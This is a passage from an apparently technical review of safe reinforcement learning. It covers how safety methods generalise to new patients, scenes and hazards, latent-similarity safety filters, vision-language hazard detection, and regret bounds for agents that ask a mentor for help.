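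Seven of the eight algorithms met the target of keeping their training patient in the safe range more than 80% of the time. With new patients, all seven missed the target, and time in range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points. For PPO-Lagrangian, a version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for harm, it fell from 85.3% to 75.2%, so a new patient spent about six hours a day outside the range instead of three and a half. The eighth algorithm kept both training and new patients in range less than 40% of the time.

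Unlike changes to a lava map, differences between patients are invisible to the agent. Two patients can have the same glucose reading and recent meals but respond differently to the same dose, so a state that looks identical to a safe one may be dangerous. García and Fernández's car had the same problem when its steering became noisier. The patient study always used one training patient, so it can't show how many would be enough.

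Kwon and colleagues added a shield that predicts each patient's glucose. It represents a patient as a weighted mixture of learned patterns and sets the weights from that patient's recent data, so it can adapt without first causing harm. If it predicts that a recommendation will take glucose below 80, it makes that recommendation much less likely. Glucose is dangerous below 70, so the threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 for prediction errors. The researchers prove that if the predictor overestimates glucose by more than 10 with probability at most $\alpha$, a permitted action takes glucose below 70 with probability at most $\alpha$.

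With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian gained 14 points for patients with type 2 diabetes who used a pump and 8 points for those with type 1. For type 2 patients without a pump, it gained only 4, and their glucose fluctuated more. The shield did almost nothing for the worst algorithm in type 1 patients, because it can only choose among actions that the policy considers. Fixed safety rules often made matters worse by repeatedly correcting high glucose too strongly, then recommending food when it fell too low.

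The proof does not cover all of the shield's behaviour. The shield stops making predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80, a range that includes the limit of 70, because it overreacted to noise there. It also discourages risky actions without ruling them out. All the patients were simulated, and unannounced meals or acute stress could invalidate the predictions.

### Learning quickly from new damage

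Sometimes earlier experience can't reveal where the hazards are. Moeini, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, put an agent in a 9 × 9 grid with 25 obstacles. The agent knew only its own position and could find an obstacle only by stepping on it. The obstacles were mostly near the centre during training and mostly near the edges in the tests.

The agent's network stays fixed during a test but receives the history of the agent's earlier episodes as input, including every collision. The agent was trained to use such histories. The agent's collisions fell and its rewards rose from one episode to the next, in this grid and in several simulated robot tasks. A competing method that updated its network during the tests failed to reduce violations. The agent carries over an ability to learn quickly from damage, so it still makes some harmful visits in each new environment.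 The user sets a limit on these visits, which in the grid ranged from 1 to 10 per episode. The agent stayed within the limit in nearly all episodes.

### Recognising risk in images

When the hazards are visible, a separate network can reduce a new scene to a few general categories of risk. *SafeLoop* (2026) does this for robot arms. A small decision network receives only four risk categories and chooses when the arm should go back to an earlier position. The researchers reused this network on unseen tasks, where a network trained directly on detailed histories got worse. To move to a real robot, they had to adapt the risk predictor but not the decision network. Rules similarly transferred well once something had identified the hazard.

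Large ready-made models might recognise hazards more broadly, but the evidence so far is inconsistent. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) added signals from a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, to PPO-Lagrangian. On unseen roads with medium traffic in a driving simulator, the share of catastrophic episodes, those with more than four times the permitted harm, fell from 41% to 26%. On new tracks in a racing task, only 2% of plain PPO-Lagrangian's episodes were catastrophic, but its car barely moved.

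Three months later, *Vision--Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) reported different results for the same method. The method's catastrophe rate was 12 percentage points lower than that of PPO-Lagrangian on the hardest roads, about the same on medium ones, and 19 points higher on the easiest, although the last figure comes from only three training runs. The harder settings had denser traffic and larger maps, and the experiment did not separate their effects, so a designer can't use these results to predict on which new roads the model would help.

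## Judging hazards by similarity in a learned representation

Comparing camera images pixel by pixel is a poor way to judge danger. Switching on a lamp changes almost every pixel but leaves a wall socket as dangerous as before, while a puddle under the socket adds danger and changes only a few pixels. Recent systems therefore compare the images' latent representations, also called encodings. The fear penalty also used the cosine similarity between encodings, but it scored only images that the agent had already received. A system that can also predict future encodings can act before the robot reaches the hazard.

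### A hazard given as a picture

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter for robots whose hazards can change. For example, a robot that sweeps a table may have to keep objects out of one corner today and collect them there tomorrow. The user shows the filter a picture of the unwanted result, and the filter keeps the robot away from anything similar. In the simulated test, a car drives at a constant 1 m/s inside a 3 m square and controls only how sharply it turns. The hazard is a circle of radius 0.5 m around the car's position in the picture.

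The system starts with a world model, as in the filter by Seo and colleagues. The model's encoder turns each image into a list of 544 numbers, $z$. The model learned from 4,000 drives with random steering, with no labels for which states were harmful.

The user's picture goes through the same encoder, which gives an encoding of the hazard, $z_c$. Comparing $z$ with $z_c$ directly works badly, probably because the encoding also contains much that has nothing to do with the user's idea of danger. The team therefore trained a small extra network, the projector, on pairs of images with known car positions. It learned to turn each encoding into a new list, $\tilde z$, so that two lists have a high cosine similarity if the cars are close together. The safety margin of a state is

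$$\ell(z; z_c) = -\cos(\tilde z, \tilde z_c).$$

The margin is −1 when a state matches the picture perfectly, and it rises as the two become less alike. A state counts as a failure if its margin is at or below a threshold $\delta$.

To set the threshold, the team took new pairs of images that showed cars within 0.5 m of each other, calculated the margin for each pair, and sorted the pairs from most to least alike. With 99 pairs and an allowed miss rate of 10%, the threshold is the 90th margin on the list, and a new pair of the same kind has at least a 90% probability of falling within it. The car experiment allowed a miss rate of only 0.5%. The earlier filter by Seo and colleagues used a similar procedure to limit false alarms. This filter can instead limit missed hazards because someone has labelled which images show the same hazard.

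A car can be doomed well before its margin reaches the threshold. Its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 m, so a car heading straight for the hazard must start turning about 1.02 m from the centre, which is twice the hazard's radius. The filter therefore also learns a safety value. Leaving out the average over random outcomes, this is

$$V(z; z_c) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(z; z_c) + \gamma \min\big\{\ell(z; z_c),\ \max_a V(z'; z_c)\big\},$$

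where $z'$ is the encoding that the world model predicts after action $a$, and $\gamma$ is close to 1. Q-learning adds up future rewards, but this value keeps the lowest margin on the best escape route.

Before each move, the filter predicts the encoding that the robot's intended action would lead to. If the safety value of that encoding is above $\delta$, the robot takes the action. Otherwise a backup policy takes over and steers toward the highest safety value it can reach. Suppose $\delta$ is −0.8, and the best escape route from the predicted state has margins of −0.6, −0.7, −0.9 and −0.5. The safety value is then about −0.9, the lowest of these margins, so the backup policy takes over even though the predicted state itself isn't yet a failure.

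All this learning happens inside the world model. For each practice run, the program picks a random image from the training data, treats it as the hazard and imagines up to 30 steps. The real car makes no harmful visits during this practice. Agrawal and colleagues assume that the user's picture shows something the world model saw in training. If the hazard is a forbidden corner of a table, images of it can be collected without damage, because the corner is harmless in itself. If the picture shows a smashed robot, the training data must include images of a robot that was actually smashed.

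The team tested the backup policy from 250 starting states that each had a safe way out:

| Filter | Unsafe states judged safe | Runs that hit the hazard |
|---|---|---|
| AnySafe | 8.2% | 7.6% |
| AnySafe without the projector | 48.0% | 16.4% |
| encodings, one fixed hazard | 4.1% | 9.2% |
| true position and heading, any hazard | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| true position and heading, one fixed hazard | 3.0% | 4.0% |

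The middle column shows the published false-positive rate. The positive class is "safe", because the published precision implies that about 78% of states were positive, and a hazard of this size can't make that many states unsafe.

AnySafe hit the hazard 19 times in 250 runs, compared with 23 for the filter trained on a single hazard in the middle of the square, so letting the user choose the hazard caused little loss of safety. A filter given the car's true position and heading hit the hazard only 3 times, so working from images caused a larger loss.

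The user can also change the hazard's size without retraining the filter. With thresholds calibrated for radii of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 m, the car's closest approach averaged 0.38, 0.48 and 0.57 m, but the car still entered the hazard in 8% to 12% of runs.

In the hardware test, a Franka robot arm swept chocolates across a table with a brush. Its world model learned from 1,300 recorded trajectories, 1,000 of them with random movements. The team recorded 30 sweeps towards forbidden areas, each with its own picture, and replayed them with the filter switched on. In fewer than 2% of states, the chocolates were closer to the forbidden area than allowed. AnySafe also had a higher success rate than LatentSafe, a set of three filters for three fixed areas, although the paper gives the success rates only in a chart.

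This comparison favours AnySafe because the pictures showed many different areas and the fixed filters had learned only three. When a picture showed one of those three, both methods gave similar safety values. When a picture showed an area between two of those areas, AnySafe detected the danger but all three fixed filters missed it.

### What the encoding leaves out

Suppose two cars are at the same spot, 0.8 m from the centre of the hazard. One faces away and is safe, while the other faces the hazard and will hit it whatever it does. The projector gives both cars about the same similarity to the hazard picture because it learned to compare only positions.

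This does no harm as long as the safety value and the backup policy use the full encoding, which includes the heading. When Agrawal and colleagues gave them only the projected version, the share of runs that hit the hazard rose from 7.6% to 49.6%. Whether the car should turn left or right depends on its heading. Testing only the classifier would have missed most of the problem, because the filter's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) fell only from 94% to 90%.

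An encoding can also place equally dangerous scenes far apart. Two pictures of chocolates in the same forbidden corner may get quite different encodings because the arm is in a different place. In the sweeping task, the team tried similarities computed directly from DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, and found them too noisy to give a useful safety value. The projector fixed this, but training it required 300 trajectories with labelled object positions.

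### Forty labels for a whole map

*COLLIE* (Luan, Mu and colleagues, 2026) uses far fewer labels. Its agent learns many behaviours, such as walking in every direction, before anyone gives it a task, which is called *skill discovery*. The agent earns reward for travelling far in its own encoding, so without guidance it also travels into hazards.

COLLIE's encoding places states close together if they occur close together in time. Training keeps the encodings of consecutive states at most 1 apart, so two states that are five steps apart can be at most 5 apart in the encoding. This assumes that danger rarely changes from one moment to the next. To show why raw measurements would be worse, Luan and colleagues compare a standing robot with a fallen one at the same spot. The two differ in only a few joint angles, but only the fallen one has failed.

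A time-based encoding doesn't fully solve this. Falling over takes only a few steps, so the encoding must place the last upright states close to the first fallen ones. Like the fear radius of Lipton and colleagues, this extends danger to the states before a fall. That is useful if the robot can still recover, but it over-generalises if the robot would not have fallen from those states anyway.

During training, a labeller rates short segments of the agent's behaviour as good, neutral or bad. Most tasks use 40 segments of 20 steps each, or 800 labelled states. For any new state $s$, the algorithm finds the distance in the encoding to the nearest bad, neutral and good state ($d_0$, $d_1$ and $d_2$) and calculates a weight:

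$$w(s) = \frac{e^{-d_1} + 2e^{-d_2}}{e^{-d_0} + e^{-d_1} + e^{-d_2}}.$$

This weight multiplies the agent's reward for a movement. If the distances are 1 to a bad state, 3 to a neutral one and 4 to a good one, the weight is 0.20. Swapping the bad and good distances raises it to 1.80, which makes the reward for the same movement nine times as large. On a map with holes, adding the weight to the reward instead of multiplying lowered the agent's score from 1,149 to 354.

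The score, called safe coverage, is the number of safe map squares the agent visits minus the number of unsafe squares it visits. The table shows results for a simulated four-legged robot, averaged over five runs. COLLIE builds on METRA, an unguided method. The last two columns are rough estimates based on the scores and the published share of visited squares that were safe.

| Map | Score, METRA | Score, COLLIE | Score, hand-made weights | Unsafe squares, METRA | Unsafe squares, COLLIE |
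|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| only the northern quarter is safe | −1,426 | 1,333 | 1,381 | 1,900 | 40 |
| only a circle of radius 20 is safe | −1,247 | 362 | 621 | 1,800 | 110 |
| four round holes | 1,179 | 1,149 | 1,296 | 600 | 130 |

On the map with holes, METRA scores slightly higher than COLLIE, although it enters more than four times as many unsafe squares. Wide exploration offsets entering unsafe squares in this score, which would be a bad trade-off for a robot that a hole could destroy.

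The time-based encoding accounts for much of COLLIE's success. When plain distances between raw states replaced it, the score fell from 1,333 to 658 on the northern map, and from 216 to 104 in a task where a running robot must not flip over. Fewer labels also lowered the score. The average on the northern map was 1,036 with 20 segments instead of 40, and 801 with 10. The standard deviation between runs rose from 129 to about 600, so some runs with few labels must have gone badly.

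To test noisy labels, the team randomly labelled states in a band along the boundary between safe and unsafe ground. With a band 1 unit wide, the score on the northern map fell by 19%, to 1,084, while the score on the circular map stayed at about 360. When real people labelled segments for the circular map, the score was 361. These results are encouraging, but the noise affected only borderline states, where a wrong label moves the boundary slightly. The test did not include wrong labels deep inside a safe area, which would make everything near them in the encoding look dangerous.

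Luan and colleagues also prove that if the best possible classifier has an error rate of $P$, the nearest-label rule has an error rate of at most $2P - 1.5P^2$, which is 9.6% when $P$ is 5%. The proof assumes unlimited labels, so that every new state has a labelled one right beside it, and 40 segments are far too few for that.

The labelled segments come from the agent's own exploration, so a labeller can mark a hole as bad only after the agent has gone into one. The safe-coverage scores measure the skills the agent ends up with and leave out the harm it did while learning them.

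### Rehearsing danger in imagination

An agent can learn about hazards from its own damage and use a world model to learn more from each harmful visit. *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) describes one such method, ITES, which has two policies. In a maze, the first picks a nearby subgoal every 20 steps, and the second moves the joints of a four-legged robot to get there. A *cost model*, a network trained on visited states, estimates the probability that a place is safe.

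The cost model discourages the first policy from picking dangerous subgoals. For the second policy, the program uses the world model to predict a random number of steps ahead, from 1 to 19, and the cost model scores only the last step. Scoring every predicted step made training less stable, and the world model's errors accumulate over long predictions. Scoring predicted steps changes how the policy learns, but the published algorithm has no filter like AnySafe's that could block a bad action just before it is taken.

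The accuracy of the cost model limits the rehearsal. ITES starts with 30,000 random steps of data collection, or at least 60 episodes of the maze. After these steps, the cost model recognised only 20% to 30% of the hazardous states, and it needed about 500,000 steps to become competent. When an agent rehearses with the early model, it will therefore pass through most of the hazards as if they were safe.

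In the maze, a hazard is any position too close to a wall, and each step there incurs a penalty of 1 point. The robot perceives its own position and joints but not the walls, so its cost model can learn where the danger is in this maze but cannot recognise a wall in another one. The robots that Grbic and Risi evolved may also have relied on fixed locations.

In a C-shaped maze with a cost limit of 25 points per episode, ITES reached the goal 88% of the time at an average cost of 15.2. Three competing safety algorithms also stayed within the limit, but only because their robots hardly moved, and none reached the goal. ITES also did best in a task where an arm pushes an object past a forbidden area, succeeding 42% of the time at a cost of 12.8.

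In a harder, W-shaped maze with a limit of 200 points, ITES succeeded 35% of the time and accumulated 183 points. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so the robot spent more than a third of its time in the danger zone and still counted as safe.

Gorbov and colleagues write that ITES consistently meets the limit across training runs. Their result for the C-shaped maze, 15.2 ± 17.3, makes this doubtful. If the ± figure is the standard deviation between the five runs, at least one run exceeded the limit of 25, because five numbers between 0 and 25 with an average of 15.2 can't have a standard deviation above about 14.

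### Hazards named in words

A vision-language model may have learned about a hazard from text and images that people produced, so the robot doesn't need to have met it. In *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*, Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) used this approach for an ANYmal, a four-legged robot, in a room under construction. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an image of the room, and it listed about ten kinds of failure. Such a query takes between 4 and 16 seconds, depending on the model, so the robot has to make it in advance.

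A second network, a text encoder, turns each kind of failure and each short description of what the robot sees into a list of numbers. A description counts as dangerous if it is closer to one of the failures than nearly all known safe descriptions are. This check takes about a hundredth of a second.

The text encoder has to distinguish a ladder from a person on a ladder. The two descriptions share a word and describe similar scenes, but only the second involves a possible injury to a worker. Ganai and colleagues tested three text encoders on data from the robot's walk through the room, and also asked three language models directly whether each description was safe.

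| Method | Hazards missed | Safe descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 encoder | 18% | 2% |
| Voyage AI encoder | 41% | 13% |
| OpenAI encoder | 49% | 18% |
| o4-mini, asked directly | 0% | 30% |
| o3-mini, asked directly | 5% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, asked directly | 11% | 60% |

The list of failures and the room were the same for all three encoders, so the miss rate ranged from 18% to 49% because of the choice of encoder alone. The ranking also depends on the setting. On invented descriptions for a self-steering boat, the Voyage AI encoder missed 3% of hazards, while Qwen2 missed 22%. A designer would need labelled hazards from the robot's surroundings to pick the right encoder, but the method is meant for places where such examples are scarce.

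Ganai and colleagues conclude that their approach is more accurate than asking a language model on the spot. In this room, that was true only of the best encoder, and only if missed hazards and false alarms count equally. Under Nesse's condition, o4-mini would be the better choice if a hazard could destroy the robot and a detour would do little harm, but it may answer too slowly.

Some hazards don't resemble their warning signs. A wet-floor sign is harmless and looks nothing like a slippery floor. In *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) use a vision-language model to write a rule such as "stay out of the area around the sign". Their program marks this area on a map and changes the robot's movements only as much as needed to keep it out. They report that this prevented unsafe plans nearly five times as often as methods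 without such reasoning. Their safety guarantee holds only if the system identifies a dangerous area before the robot enters it. They also note that an area that is hard to detect in one image will probably be hard to detect in the next, so a second image helps less than one might expect.

In *Autonomous VR-Based Risk Detection for Situational Awareness in Dangerous Settings* (2026), GPT-4o found 18 of 19 hazards in a test scene and missed a cylinder that stood behind another object. It also reported two objects that did not exist and mislabeled two real hazards, and the study counts all four errors as false positives. One of the mislabeled hazards was an unsecured gas cylinder, which the model described as being in a safety zone. A robot that acted on this label would treat the cylinder as safe, so in practice the model missed this hazard too. All of the errors occurred where objects stood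 close together.

*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (2026) compared three models on three robot tasks and found that the model that assessed the current situation most accurately did not always give the earliest warning.

*HazardArena* (2026) is the most direct test of whether models can distinguish scenes that look alike but differ in danger. It tests vision-language-action models, which turn images and instructions directly into robot movements. Each safe scene is paired with an unsafe twin that requires the same movements, so a failure can't be due to poor motor skill. Further training on safe scenes alone taught the models the movements but not when those movements are dangerous, so they got better at the safe tasks but also carried out more hazardous actions in the unsafe twins.

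The researchers tried two remedies. A vision-language model that checked the robot's actions also missed some hazards, and robots trained to refuse dangerous tasks tended to react to superficial patterns in the scene. The same trends appeared on a physical Franka arm.

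## Asking for help in unfamiliar states

A robot that cannot tell whether a scene is dangerous could ask someone before it acts. Similarly, García and Fernández's car handed control to a baseline controller in states far from its stored cases, though it still had collisions. Later work proves how well an agent can perform with a *mentor*, a person or program that shows on request what it would do in the current state. The proofs depend on a similarity measure because the agent has to decide which of the mentor's earlier answers apply to the current state.

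### Heaven or Hell

Suppose an agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step, the other leads to a state that gives 0, and the agent can't leave either state. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had described a similar trap and paired it with a second environment in which the two actions are swapped.

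No learning rule does well in both environments. Before its first choice, the agent has seen nothing that distinguishes them, so it picks the first of the two actions with the same probability $p$ in each. Over the next 1,000 steps, its expected loss is $1000(1-p)$ points in one environment and $1000p$ in the other, so it is at least 500 points in one of them. Trying an action would reveal which environment the agent is in, but by then the agent could no longer use that information.

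An agent's *regret* is the reward it misses compared with some reference policy. Learning theorists usually want regret to be *sublinear*, meaning that the average regret per step goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. In Heaven or Hell, the average stays at one half or more in at least one environment, however many steps the agent takes.

Most theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every error or starts over after each episode. The theorem on curious agents avoids it too, because even an agent that deliberately enters Hell can meet the theorem's standard, as *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) acknowledges.

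A mentor who knows the two actions solves the problem with a single answer. But a real agent is rarely in exactly the same state twice. If it asked for help in every new state, the mentor would have to answer at almost every step, which would be about as much work as doing the task.

### When advice carries over

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, set out a condition under which old answers help in new states. Let $\mu_t(s,a)$ be the probability that the agent avoids a catastrophe at step $t$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes these probabilities. It learns only from the mentor's actions, and $\pi^m(s)$ stands for the action the mentor would take in $s$. *Local generalisation* requires a constant $L$ such that, for all states $s$ and $s'$,

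$$|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))| \le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

Both terms on the left are chances of staying safe in $s$. The first is for the mentor's own choice there, and the second is for the choice the mentor made in $s'$. Suppose $L$ is 0.5 and the mentor has steered the office robot around the white socket. If the brass socket is at distance 0.2, copying that manoeuvre there is at most 0.1 less likely to be safe than what the mentor would do. At distance 2 the condition allows a difference of 1, so copying it could be fatal.

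The Lipschitz condition behind SafeMDP limits how fast danger can change from state to state, while local generalisation limits how fast the mentor's advice can become wrong with distance, which is often less demanding. If the mentor turns a rover back both 20 cm and 10 cm from a cliff, the left side of the local generalisation condition is zero however deep the drop. The condition is harder to meet where the advice changes. If each move covers 50 cm, the mentor might drive forward at 51 cm from the edge and turn back at 49 cm. A rover at 49 cm that copied the move from 51 cm would fall, so $L$ would have to be at least 50 per metre.

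Plaut and colleagues defend the condition with the example of spots on an X-ray. A spot of 3 mm and one of 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, describing a spot by its size alone would violate the condition, but a better description would treat the two spots as dissimilar. The agent doesn't have to know this description, or $L$, as long as something gives it the distance to the nearest relevant state. I think the condition is harder to meet in practice than in theory, because whatever supplies the distance must already account for the jump at 3 mm.

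### The rule for asking

The agent keeps a list of states in which it asked for help and what the mentor did there. At each step, the method in the 2025 paper works as follows:

1. An ordinary learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do and proposes that action.
2. The agent finds the nearest state on its list in which the mentor took *the proposed action*.
3. If that state is within a distance $\varepsilon$, the agent takes the proposed action.
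4. Otherwise, the agent asks, does what the mentor does, and adds the state and the action to its list.

The restriction in the second step keeps the algorithm from treating an action as safe just because the state resembles one where the mentor did something else. Suppose the algorithm proposes mopping at the brass socket. The white socket is close in feature space, but the mentor went around it, so it doesn't count as a reason to mop. If the nearest state in which the mentor mopped is far away in feature space, such as a bare patch of floor, the robot asks for help.

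The agent can still make mistakes, but each one adds little risk. If it takes an action that the mentor would not have taken, there is a state within $\varepsilon$ where the mentor did take it. By local generalisation, the mistake lowers the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most $L\varepsilon$. If the learning algorithm makes at most $R$ mistakes on average, the total extra risk is at most $L\varepsilon R$.

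The agent also asks some questions at random times, even in familiar states, because the learning algorithm needs answers. In the published algorithm, the agent still follows its own proposal after asking these questions and uses the answers only to learn.

### What the two papers guarantee

The 2024 paper deals only with survival. The probability of avoiding catastrophe over $T$ steps is the product of the probabilities for the single steps, and the regret is the mentor's product minus the agent's:

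$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,\pi^m(s_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t).$$

If the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.99999 per step and the agent with 0.9999, their probabilities of surviving 1,000 steps are about 0.990 and 0.905, and the agent's regret is the difference, 0.085. Plaut and colleagues prove that the expected total regret goes to zero as the number of steps $T$ grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help. Proving only that the average regret per step goes to zero would be a much weaker result, because one fatal accident in a million steps also gives a low average.

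This regret evaluates the mentor in the states that the agent reached. An agent that had driven itself into a corner where even the mentor would probably crash would incur little regret for the crash. The 2025 paper therefore runs the mentor separately from the same starting point and compares the total rewards. An agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven then has a regret of $T-1$. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the expected regret and the expected number of questions are sublinear:

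$$\text{regret} = O\!\Big(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\big)\Big), \qquad \text{questions} = O\!\Big(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\big(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\big)\Big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of dimensions in a state's description, and $D$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent meets. The designer must supply a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and $d$ measures how varied that class is. Finally, $\sigma$ limits how concentrated the distribution of the next state can be, since no set of states may be more than $1/\sigma$ times as likely as it is under some fixed distribution. Without the constants, the two papers compare as follows.

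| | 2024 paper | 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Extra risk of catastrophe over all $T$ steps | $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ | $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$ |
| Questions | $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |
| Reward lost compared with the mentor | not covered | $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ |

With the newer method, the agent asks fewer questions, but the bound on the risk shrinks slightly more slowly. According to Plaut and colleagues, theirs is the first guarantee of sublinear regret for an agent that faces irreversible errors, infinitely many possible states and no resets. It also resolves the open problem at the end of the 2024 paper.

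### Three reductions

Each of the proof's three steps converts an algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for a harder one. Suppose $T$ is 10,000, the state is a single number between 0 and 1, $L$ is 1, and there are two actions. The paper's settings are then $\varepsilon = T^{-1/2} = 0.01$ and $T^{3/4} = 1{,}000$ random questions.

The easy problem is to predict the mentor's action when someone reveals the right answer after every step. For suitable classes of policies, a known algorithm makes at most $d$ mistakes in total, however long it runs. The first reduction gives the algorithm only one answer in ten, which multiplies the bound by ten. If $d = 1$, the new bound is 10 expected mistakes.

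The second reduction adds the familiarity rule. Each of the 10 mistakes now adds at most 0.01 to the risk, so the total extra risk is at most 0.1. The rule also leads to about 200 questions about unfamiliar states, compared with the 1,000 random ones.

The third reduction converts the safety guarantee into a reward guarantee without changing the algorithm. The agent never sees the probabilities $\mu_t$, so its behaviour doesn't depend on them, and the bound of 0.1 holds for every set of probabilities that satisfies local generalisation. Setting them to the chance of ending up in particular states shows that the states the agent visits are nearly as good as those the mentor would visit. A mistake at the start can lose the agent one point on every later step, so the extra risk is multiplied by $T$. The total regret is at most 10 + 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,010 points, or about 0.1 per step.

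### The price of many dimensions

The regret per step in the theorem shrinks as $T^{-1/(2n+2)}$. If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, the regret per step takes $10^{2n+2}$ steps to fall to 0.1.

| Dimensions | Steps until the average loss is 0.1 | Questions by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{4}$ | $10^{3}$ |
| 2 | $10^{6}$ | $10^{5}$ |
| 3 | $10^{8}$ | $10^{7}$ |
| 10 | $10^{22}$ | $10^{21}$ |

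At ten decisions per second, $10^4$ steps take 17 minutes and $10^{22}$ steps take more than 2,000 times the age of the universe. Even then, the agent would still ask for help on every tenth step. Including the logarithm raises the figure for one dimension from $10^4$ steps to about 2 billion when the other constants are 1.

This happens because the list of answered questions has to cover the space of states. Covering a line of length 1 at a spacing of 0.01 takes about 100 stored states. At the same spacing, a square takes about 10,000 and a ten-dimensional cube about $10^{20}$. AnySafe's encodings of camera images had 544 dimensions.

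These are worst-case bounds, so an agent may learn much faster, for example if the states it meets vary in only a few ways. Plaut and colleagues also expect a large improvement if the agent starts with recorded data instead of an empty list. They point out that Ortner and Ryabko (2012) obtained the same exponent for agents that can recover from every error, so danger is not the main reason for the slow rate.

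Kosoy's result does not depend on dimensions, because it assumes finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses about the environment and the advisor. The advisor must take only safe actions, and must take the best action with at least some small probability. The agent takes an action itself only if the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis the agent still considers. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. As observations rule out hypotheses, the agent gradually delegates less. It can eventually perform better than its advisor, whereas the proof by Plaut and colleagues guarantees only that the agent performs nearly as well as its mentor.

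Kosoy's bound on the average loss now grows with the number of hypotheses, $N$. It is a multiple of $N^{3/2}T^{-1/4}$, where $T$ is roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans. If there are 100 hypotheses and we ignore the other factors, the bound falls to 0.1 only when the agent plans $10^{16}$ steps ahead. A hundred hypotheses is also very few for a robot in the real world.

### When the mentor's policy has no pattern

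Similarity between states is not enough by itself for an agent to avoid catastrophe while rarely asking for help. The 2024 paper proves that, without a restriction on the mentor's policy, any agent that asks for help at a rate approaching zero has a worst-case regret that approaches 1. In that worst case, the mentor never causes a catastrophe and the agent almost certainly does. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and all future states in advance.

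The proof divides the line from 0 to 1 into $f$ equal sections. In each section, a coin toss decides which of two actions is safe. The other action is harmless at the section's borders and most dangerous in the middle, where it causes a catastrophe with probability $L/(2f)$. The danger changes gradually enough to satisfy local generalisation, but an answer in one section gives no information about the next.

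Suppose $L$ is 1, there are 10,000 sections, and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The agent never asks a question in at least 9,000 of the sections, so it can only guess there. It guesses wrong on about 450,000 steps, with an average risk of 1 in 40,000 each time. Its chance of surviving is about $e^{-11.25}$, or 1 in 77,000. An agent that asked once in every section would be perfectly safe, but an environment can always have more sections than the agent asks questions.

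The positive theorems therefore require a *learnable* policy, one from a class in which answers in some states help to predict answers in others. The best policy in Adventure Seeker, turning back above some height, comes from a very simple class. But even this class can't be learned if an adversary picks every state exactly, because the adversary can keep choosing heights between the highest "go on" and the lowest "turn back" so far. The limit $\sigma$ on the concentration of the next state's distribution rules this out.

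Local generalisation is also necessary. Plaut and colleagues show that if any deviation from the mentor can be fatal, the agent must make no mistakes at all, and it cannot guarantee that even when the policy is learnable.

### Who answers, and how soon

Both guarantees are relative to the mentor's performance. A mentor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step gets through 10,000 steps without one only 37% of the time, and an agent that performs equally well has no regret. For high-stakes uses, Plaut and colleagues want a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest it may be better to avoid applications where no such mentor exists. The agent asks mostly about states that are new to it, and the mentor may be least reliable in those states if they are new to the mentor too.

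The mentor also has to be available. In the three-dimensional case, the agent asks about ten million questions before its average loss falls to 0.1. At ten seconds per answer, a person would need more than three years without a break to answer them all. A surgeon who supervises a surgical robot is already there to answer questions, but a company with thousands of delivery robots could hardly assign a person to each.

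The theory also assumes that the environment does not change while the agent waits for an answer. A quick reply might take two seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres. In the CoinRun experiments by Kenton and colleagues, the agent often could not change course by the time a warning was most reliable. A robot can ask in time only if it notices unfamiliar conditions while it can still stop, so the designer would need to add a safety margin that neither theorem includes.

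Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not yet practical. It has to compare a finite sample of policies that approximates the whole class. For a class with $d = 3$ and an accuracy of 1 in 10,000, the general bound on the sample's size is $(41 \times 10{,}000)^3$, or about $7 \times 10^{16}$ policies.

### Do agents notice what is unfamiliar?

Both papers by Plaut and colleagues are theoretical and assume that the agent measures distances perfectly. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested how well a trained agent recognises an unfamiliar state. They used CoinRun with the coin always at the far right during training and in random places during testing. An agent trained this way tends to run past the coin to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on levels with moved coins, acted as the mentor.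 They tested each method of deciding when to ask for help on 1,000 levels.

Five methods measured how unsure the agent was about its next action. Asking for help raised the score with all of them, even when the agent asked rarely. But the agent mostly asked after it had reached the wall and found no coin, and rarely when it came across the coin in the middle of the level. This may be because the agent was unsure about as often in the new levels as in the old ones. A threshold that flagged 20% of steps in training also flagged about 20% in testing.

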